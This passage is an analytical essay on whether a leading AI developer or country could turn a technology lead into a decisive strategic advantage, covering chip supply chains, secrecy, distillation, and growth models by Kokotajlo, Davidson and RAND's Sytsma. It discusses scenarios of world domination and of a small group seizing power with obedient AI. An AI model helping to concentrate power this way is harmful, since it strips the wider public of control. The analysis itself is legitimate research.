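Algorithms are the input that a developer can most easily produce for itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that they had contributed most to recent gains in models' abilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most capable of their time, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, gave the same figure and added that some models had used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

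An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 29,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in 100 days. At $2 an hour per chip, this would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent about 70 times as much on research computing in the first half of 2026.

The difference goes largely to experiments and to models that Anthropic has not released. This explains how Kaplan can give algorithms most of the credit and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by testing many ideas on many chips. Some ideas also help only in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*.

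A developer with excellent algorithms could train one very good model with a modest number of chips. Without many more chips, it would struggle to find the next set of algorithms or to serve enough customers to pay for that research.

### China's attempt to make its own chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. China can still buy many older machines, read foreign research and trade in nearly everything else. It therefore faces autarky in a few goods that are very hard to replace. Goods of this kind accounted for most of the gains from trade in Ossa's calculations.

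China's largest chip maker, SMIC, has no EUV machines, so it prints a layer in several passes on older ones. TSMC began mass production of what the industry calls 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC's version appeared in Huawei's phones in 2023. TSMC reached the next major generation in 2020, and SMIC produced something close to it in late 2025. The lag of about five years is similar to the CIA's estimate for Soviet microprocessors in 1984.

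As with Soviet computers, these dates understate the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the chips Huawei made that year had about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to 4% in 2026. Both men favoured strict controls, and Huawei's supporters expected it to produce more.

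Some of this output contained foreign parts. When the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's AI chips in 2025, it found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled.

The extra passes add to the cost and spoil more chips. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for advanced chips and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and does about 1.7 times as many operations a second as an Nvidia system with 72. The Huawei system uses nearly four times as much electricity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. China can tolerate this because it generates twice as much electricity as the United States.

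Chinese developers have trained many of their models on Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules tightened, rented abroad or smuggled in. So although the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, this doesn't show that Chinese-made chips are good enough. On paper, Huawei's 200,000 chips could carry out about five training runs of 10^26 operations at once, but that would leave little computing capacity for experiments or customers.

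China's isolation is now partly its own choice. In 2025 Chinese officials told large companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, which gave Huawei a protected market like the one Napoleon's blockade gave French cotton spinners. That December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than any China could legally buy before, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

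Reuters reported the same month that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to make them by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a prototype in 2001 and didn't reach commercial production until 2019, but it also had to find out whether the method would work.

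### The price of making every chip at home

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association, estimates the cost of national self-sufficiency in chips. If every major region made all the chips it used, the regions would together have to invest at least $1 trillion more upfront, and chips would cost 35 to 65% more. The American share of the investment would be $350 billion to $420 billion, and China's would be $175 billion to $250 billion.

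The industry profits from selling abroad, so it had a reason to make self-sufficiency look expensive. But factories cost more to build than they did in 2021, and AI has greatly increased demand for chips, so the real cost today is probably higher than the 2021 estimate. Even so, Anthropic alone has committed more money to future compute than the United States would have needed for full self-sufficiency under that estimate.

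The higher prices would not delay a developer much either. If chips are half the cost of compute, a 35 to 65% rise in chip prices would leave a developer with 15 to 25% less compute for the same money. If its budget grows fourfold a year, it would make up the loss in six to eleven weeks.

Time is a much larger obstacle. The estimate covers factories and running costs, but a developer cannot quickly buy what engineers at ASML, Zeiss and TSMC have learned over decades. By the same arithmetic as for Soviet chips, a developer whose chips were five years behind the best would get less than a quarter as much computing from the same number of them. That loss is more than a year's growth in its budget, and it would last for as long as its chip makers stayed behind.

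### Permission from governments

A developer that has all its chips, power and researchers may still need a government's consent to sell. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not offer again until 1 July. A June executive order had called for developers to show the government their best models up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode and argues that the result is nevertheless a licensing system in practice.

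According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Washington could impose further restrictions that stop it from serving customers linked to China, and that Beijing could keep out American models in return.

A state laboratory would not have to worry about its own government in this way, but it would still depend on other governments. An American one would need the Netherlands to keep licensing ASML's exports and Taiwan to keep letting TSMC export its most advanced chips.

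## Selling some products while keeping the best technology secret

A developer that depends on other people's chips, electricity and money can still practise selective secrecy, as the Murano glassmakers did, by selling its older products and using the newest ones only in-house. This is the main way round Hanson's argument, because the developer gives up very little trade.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that an AI project could win by selling some products while keeping its best technology secret. He accepted a forecast he had heard from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would develop like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects advancing together. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow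 complete world domination.

Kokotajlo thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. His example was the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough. One reader objected that the German tanks would have run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied them. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right. Such an army would have much the same problem as a country in autarky, because it could not get the supplies it needed from the rest of the world.

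### Hoarding or trading ideas

In Kokotajlo's model, each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish or hoard them. A project can use all published discoveries plus its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more.

He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" once progress sped up, and to live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for perhaps five years. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was then losing about a billion dollars a year. He also expected leaks to speed up much less than research, since spies would still be people who had to infiltrate organizations. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union had needed four more years to build a bomb.

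Christiano replied that the model left out trade in private ideas. Suppose ten projects each make 10 private discoveries a year, and nine of them license everything to one another. Each of the nine can use 90 new ideas, while the tenth has only its own 10 if it neither buys nor sells licences. If it buys licences from the others, it can use all 100, but it has to pay for them without selling anything of its own.

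He also thought that AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and less from rare insights. A project would therefore need physical equipment from the rest of the economy even if every idea were public. Projects that sold their technology could afford more of this equipment. If a company's secrets made it hugely productive, it could grow rich by selling products.

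Leading AI developers do not license their training methods to one another, so the exchange Christiano described happens mainly through suppliers. A developer that rents a TPU benefits from thousands of private discoveries by Google, TSMC and ASML without learning any of them. Because the developer pays with money, revenue matters more to the argument than the exchange of secrets.

Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that a company could compromise by selling the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo agreed that companies would do this whenever they could.

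### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which he said none of his critics had caught. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, published in early 2021, he explained that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead, by the number of ideas the leader has that the follower lacks and by clock time in months or years.

Suppose knowledge grows at a continuous rate r, and the leader has k times as much as the follower. The follower catches up with the leader's present position after a time t such that e^(rt) = k, so the clock-time lead is

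t = ln(k) / r.

With k at 1.35, the lead is 3 years if r is 0.1 a year, but only 0.3 years if r is 1.

| Leader's knowledge compared with the follower's (k) | Lead if r = 0.1 | Lead if r = 0.3 | Lead if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 times | 7 months | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 1.35 times | 3 years | 1 year | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | 6.9 years | 2.3 years | 8 months |
| 20 times | 30 years | 10 years | 3 years |

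To keep a three-year lead while growth speeds up tenfold, the leader has to go from 1.35 times the follower's knowledge to 20 times. That is as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years at the old pace. Kokotajlo assumed that a project could carry a lead typical of today into a period of much faster progress and keep most of it.

Whether the lead lasts depends on what causes the speed-up. Kokotajlo compared two projects that hoard everything to identical cars accelerating up a ramp. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind the first. Similarly, suppose each project's growth rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per year when its own knowledge reaches a certain level. If the leader reaches that level three years before the follower, it will be 20 times ahead by the time the follower gets there.

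If most progress comes from published work, the leader and the follower both benefit from it, and the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Suppose the leader has 135 ideas and the follower has 100. The leader then gains 900 public ideas and 100 of its own. The follower gains the same 900 and, if its research is proportionally smaller, 74 of its own. The leader is now 61 ideas ahead instead of 35, but it has only 1.06 times as many as the follower, which is a lead of three weeks at the faster growth rate.

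Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a decisive advantage if a project could hold it. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start would probably gain such an advantage. Jones's growth model gives some reason to doubt this. If research effort grows by 4.5% a year, a laboratory that does 30% of the world's research and reads the rest ends up about eight years ahead of outsiders. If effort grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, the lead is three months, slightly below Kokotajlo's minimum.

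OpenAI's records show how a speed-up shortens leads. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns to follow instructions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A follower whose log loss is 0.022 higher than the leader's would therefore have been a year behind at the old pace but is about seven weeks behind at the new one, provided that the follower has sped up too.

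### What developers keep back

Developers already keep some of their best models from the public. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only organizations that pass a check can use Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards. This restriction limits dangerous uses more than it protects trade secrets, since a rival can study most of the model's abilities through Fable.

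Models that a company uses only internally are closer to what Kokotajlo had in mind. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's, noting that laboratories rarely share such data. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, released on 9 November. So Anthropic had a model clearly better than its public one, but probably for about a month at most. OpenAI's chart also ended with an unreleased model.

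Companies have also become more secretive about methods. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's size or training, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a review published that November of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers".

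Some AI companies are becoming more closed while others are opening up. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 for open models, which anyone can download. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Chinese company Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek succeeded with an open one. A leader that keeps its ideas secret can therefore still learn from plenty of other people's work, though its closest rivals share less.

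### Learning from a rival's answers

Wei Dai's compromise works less well for language models than for search engines. A page of search results reveals little about how to build a search engine, but a language model's answers are good training material for other models. DeepSeek, for example, trained other companies' models on answers from R1, a practice developers loosely call distillation.

Training a model on a competitor's answers takes surprisingly little text. Epoch AI calculates that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough in R1's case, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers.

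Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, works less well for smaller models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. A version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and badly elsewhere. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company match a rival while using several times less computing power. That probably isn't enough for Chinese companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power to catch up.

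Rivals can also copy a method after learning only that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders copy too, and a follower that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

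Withholding a model therefore has two benefits, since the developer alone gets its help with research and rivals can't train on its answers.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide the clearest public measure of followers' progress. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

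Other tests give longer gaps between open-weight models and the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own estimates, including an October 2026 estimate for cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute reports its own cybersecurity tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

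| Source | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

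The last two rows suggest that public tests overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers train the models for those tests. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from its level of 6–10 months for most of 2025.

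These figures don't measure how much of the lead comes from secrecy. The makers of open models usually have far less computing power, which Epoch AI considers the main reason they trail. The leading company's nearest rival is also usually another closed developer, which may trail by much less than the makers of open models do. Still, these gaps are much shorter than the three-year lead at the top of Kokotajlo's range.

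### What it costs to keep a model private

A company that sells nothing gets the full benefit of secrecy but depends on investors for money. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a month, and Sutskever had begun to say that the plan might change.

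When Kokotajlo wrote in 2019, investors alone could easily have funded a leading project for five years. Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic stopped selling now and its compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, the roughly $212 billion it has raised but not yet spent would last about 18 months. The money would last about five years if Anthropic froze spending at the present level, but its rivals would soon have far more computing power.

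Delaying a release is much cheaper than giving up sales. By the earlier estimate, Claude would make research 35% faster if it did its share of the work instantly. If rivals would get the same speedup from a model by buying access, keeping that model private for six months gains about two months of progress on them. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue over those six months would be $33.6 billion. If a tenth of that depended on offering the newest model, the delay would cost $3.4 billion, or about one month's compute. If half did, it would cost five months' compute, which is probably worth more than a two-month gain.

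The shorter the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones, the less time a leading company can keep a new model to itself without losing customers. If it sold only models more than six months old, it would be charging for performance that customers could match on many tests with a free download. Some customers would stay for better service and stronger results on private tests, but prices would fall.

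A government doesn't face this limit, because it can tax the companies that do sell. Kokotajlo raised this possibility in 2019, and Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others in technology and then win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. A secret state project would share in the growth of the whole economy and have access to whatever the companies published, though the government would have to obtain their unpublished methods by agreement or force.

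### Leads that outsiders can't measure

Raschka cautions that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so an open model three months behind a public one could be six months behind a laboratory's best private model. Kaplan's charts suggest that Anthropic's private lead over its own products was short in late 2026, but they come from one company that chose to publish them. The charts also leave out the methods and experimental results that would help Anthropic build its next model.

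In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world cannot see what is happening inside AI laboratories, and proposed regular reports on how much research AI does and how companies divide their computing power. Such reports would make a sudden private advance harder to hide, but would not easily show who was ahead. OpenAI measured its loss on samples of its own code, so readers can't compare its curve with Anthropic's to see which company has the better model.

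## Models of an AI leader outgrowing everyone else

The catch-up formula in the first section gives each side a fixed growth rate, so a small project needs a large advantage for many years. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued that if economies grew faster as they got larger, the leading country in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing, without attacking anyone.

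Davidson called the essay speculative and left out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. He also left out nuclear weapons, which already let Russia resist pressure from the United States, whose economy is more than ten times as large.

### Growth that speeds up with size

A rich country today can't quickly turn its income into more workers. It could if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in Davidson's scenario automates both mental and physical work. The country would spend its income on chips and robots, which would do more work and earn the money for still more chips and robots. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, Y:

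(dY/dt) / Y = k × Y.

If output starts at Y0, this gives

Y = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t).

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(k × Y0), which happens sooner for an economy that starts larger. The formula can therefore describe a real economy only until that economy runs into physical limits.

Davidson gives the example of two countries on the same growth path, with the leader's output 50% larger. At today's growth rate of 3%, the leader is 14 years ahead. It stays 14 years ahead as both countries speed up, so the ratio between their outputs grows. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country.

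This argument counts heavily against isolation for any country with less than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, the others would act as one economy three times as large and would reach runaway growth in a third of the time the United States would take. If the United States grew by 3% a year at first, the others would start at 9%, and the American share of world output would fall from 25% to under 5% in ten years and to half a percent in eleven.

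A bloc that starts with 51% of world output outgrows the rest of the world, but slowly at first. With the same k, its share is 52.5% after ten years and 75% after sixteen, and it reaches 95% within another four months.

### Getting to half of world output

Davidson therefore concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If that ratio also rose eightfold, to 8:3, the United States would produce about 70% of world output. The same rise would give China two-thirds.

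Britain's rise took four centuries, and much of it came from having more people. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world population roughly tripled in that time, so its income per head rose a little under threefold relative to the world average. A rise of that size would leave the United States with just short of half of world output. Davidson could reply that AI workers would play the part of Britain's extra people, but that would help the United States only if it had far more of them than other countries.

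The United States and its allies could pass the threshold without such a rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50% of world output.

Davidson then considers the objection that no country can make everything it needs. He imagines that the United States, with more than half of world output, stops trading, and that output everywhere falls to a third of its former level. The United States would still have more than half of world output, and it would soon recover if economies were by then doubling every year or faster. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

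This reply depends on both sides losing about equally. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of its output, while the others lose one-third of theirs. The leader then has 43% of the remaining output, and the others outgrow it. With fixed growth rates, even a large one-time loss only delays a fast-growing project. With hyperbolic growth, the same loss can reverse the result, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. The trade models suggest that the larger side usually loses less, but they may not hold for a leader that depends on a few foreign suppliers such as ASML.

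Another objection is that the winners would have reason to fear one another. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expect this might prefer that no group try to outgrow the rest. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop its own citizens from splitting off.

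### How quickly technology would spread

Davidson finds one objection most convincing, that other countries would copy the leader. He thinks OpenAI made reasoning models much easier to reproduce just by announcing its first one with a graph showing that it did better when given more computing power. A foreign company can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how it works.

The leader's companies would have strong reasons to spread its technology. AI can supply plans and instructions, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, for example, and German factories would then build the new robots. If the American government banned such sales, it would make the country poorer to raise its share of world output, and Chinese companies might sell to those manufacturers instead.

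Davidson thinks a government could prevent this only with a large, well-coordinated effort. He can imagine such an effort if a small group seized power and ran the government with obedient AI, or if the United States and its allies extended their current export controls to keep AGI from authoritarian countries.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that people would copy the leader's technology at human speed. If AI made that technology advance 100 times faster than today, foreign engineers might still need months to take a product apart and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the engineers would have powerful AI too. Kokotajlo agreed that this would speed up copying, but doubted that other countries would have good enough AI in time.

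Davidson also describes a way to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took control of the rest could hold far more resources than everyone else. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the resources in space, which would preserve its lead without increasing it.

### One company or one small country

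Davidson thinks it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to own more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up.

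He puts the rest of the world's capital at about 400 trillion dollars, or four times a yearly output of 100 trillion. Suppose the company acquires 1 trillion dollars of capital and has nine months left. If this capital can build a copy of itself every month, it doubles nine times:

1 trillion × 2^9 = 512 trillion.

World output is now closer to $128 trillion. By the same rule, the others would have about $512 trillion of capital, and the company would only just match them.

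The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrived. At that rate, the company would have only 1.7 trillion dollars of capital after nine months and would need more than eight and a half years to reach 400 trillion. He later added that the nine months should start after an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems did AI research. By then the company would have much better AI to design its factories, so he now considers the scenario more plausible, though he told a reader that he would still bet against it.

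Kokotajlo went further, arguing that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the world if it were six months ahead in a very fast intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. It would sell software, medicines and entertainment, use the money to buy raw materials, and build factories run by robots. He conceded that the United States would probably catch up quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power. Israel in this scenario practises selective secrecy, so it still needs the rest of the world as customer and supplier.

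Davidson pointed out that suppliers such as ASML would have bargaining power, because ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for the next company to build equally good AI. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy from ASML's own suppliers and build the machines itself, which Davidson thought would take many months. Foreign governments could also tax any factories the leader built on their land. Both agreed that the leader would win if it could acquire more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the intelligence explosion, but Kokotajlo was more confident that robots and factories could multiply that fast.

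### RAND's model of two blocs

The economist Tobias Sytsma, of the research organisation RAND, built a model of how a temporary lead in AGI could become permanent. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, uses that name for a situation in which a leader pulls away faster than copying and investment can bring the follower back. The model has two blocs and tracks three gaps between them: in the quality of their AI (x), in how widely they use it (z) and in hardware (h). Once the initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

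dx/dt = λ1 × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λ2 × z

dh/dt = μ × y + λ3 × h.

Here y is the gap in income. A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. If λ1 is positive, better AI directly speeds up further AI improvement, as in an intelligence explosion. The other numbers link the gaps to one another. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI increase its use, and μ measures how much of any extra income goes into hardware. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, another term slows the growth of z.

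A lead can grow even if the follower copies quickly. When hardware is plentiful and both λ1 and λ2 are negative, the gap widens if

β × ρ > λ1 × λ2.

If the gaps in quality and use would each close by 20% a year, the right side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09, so the leader pulls away.

Sytsma examines four cases, in which hardware is either plentiful or scarce and investment responds either quickly or slowly. Scarce hardware holds the leader back at first, but can later protect its lead if the leader's higher income lets it build data centres faster than the follower can. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the widening of the gap but can't prevent it.

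Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, choosing most of the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The table divides the runs by how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
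| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A 100-fold gap after 20 years means the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher at the end. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

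The high share of runs with a widening gap comes mostly from one assumption. Sytsma drew λ1 evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, included an intelligence explosion from the start. The model's stability conditions imply that the gap widens in all of them. These runs also account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvesting income in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and the loop between using AI and improving it drove two. In the roughly 1,500 runs where a lead in AI quality tended to fade by itself, only about one in 18 ended with a 100-fold gap, and the gap closed in more than half.

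Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Moderately strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 6% of those with one.

The model captures little of the cost of isolation, because its blocs have almost nothing to lose by being isolated. Both produce the same single good, with no explicit trade between them apart from capital flows. The follower copies the leader at a fixed rate whether or not it buys the leader's products. Sytsma acknowledges that trade could widen or narrow the gaps. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and stays under its owners' control.

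### Whether AI research can speed up without more chips

Both Davidson's company and Sytsma's extreme cases depend heavily on an intelligence explosion. The fastest kind would come from software alone, since new chip factories take years to build. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for computing power one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion, because a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

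Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, which economists describe with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for missing chips with more or better thinking, such as choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, adding researchers soon has little effect.

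Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally at first, and that a laboratory then gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the laboratory's effective research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58. It only doubles if σ is 0.5, and doesn't rise at all if σ is 0.

With σ below 1, software alone can cause an explosion only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion. This requires p above 1 in the growth formula used earlier, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Even for computer chips, p is only about 0.8, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues.

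To estimate σ, the two economists looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research between people and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the laboratories bought far more computing power per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour and chips replace each other easily.

They then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run on models nearly as large as the latest ones. Models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each computation became cheaper. Yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this measure, adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing.

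Neither estimate is reliable. There were only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. The economists had a figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio held for every laboratory in every year. That could seriously distort the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

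Later work has not settled the question. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on computing power mixed. They think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Small experiments can mislead, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might get better at this.

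Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about the problem of ideas getting harder to find. They use a number, r, to compare the growth in research labour that better AI brings with the rising difficulty of research. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research put it between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty. If AI did all the research, r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to start this acceleration, but they thought it was probably getting close. The group includes Davidson and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who know the work well but have a stake in it.

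Two other papers from autumn 2026 do not resolve the dispute over computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of chips for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers among the things that could weaken self-improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can replace human researchers, but leaves limits on computing power for experiments and training to future research.

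If experiments do need many more chips, a leader can't rely on secrecy and clever software. It has to keep buying chips from the same few suppliers as its rivals, and its research can speed up only as fast as those suppliers deliver.

### How much a self-copying factory would have to buy

Physical capital that doubles every month would have to make nearly all of its own parts. Yudkowsky's imaginary nanofactory made all of its own. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team looked at what this would take with more ordinary machines. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would dig up soil, refine it and build a copy of itself in a year.

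The team calculated the factory's closure, the share of its needs it could meet itself, by comparing the elements in lunar soil with three lists of elements a factory might need. Common elements such as iron and silicon are easy to get, but rare ones require the factory to process far more soil.

| List of elements | Soil needed per kilogram of product, for full closure |
|---|---|
| 18 elements, for a factory designed for the Moon | 45 kg |
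| 28 elements, based on average American use | 1,631 kg |
| 84 elements, based on all American industry | 2,984 kg |

On all three lists, the factory could reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last tenth therefore required between ten and a thousand times as much material. NASA's team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95% and import the rest from Earth as "vitamins".

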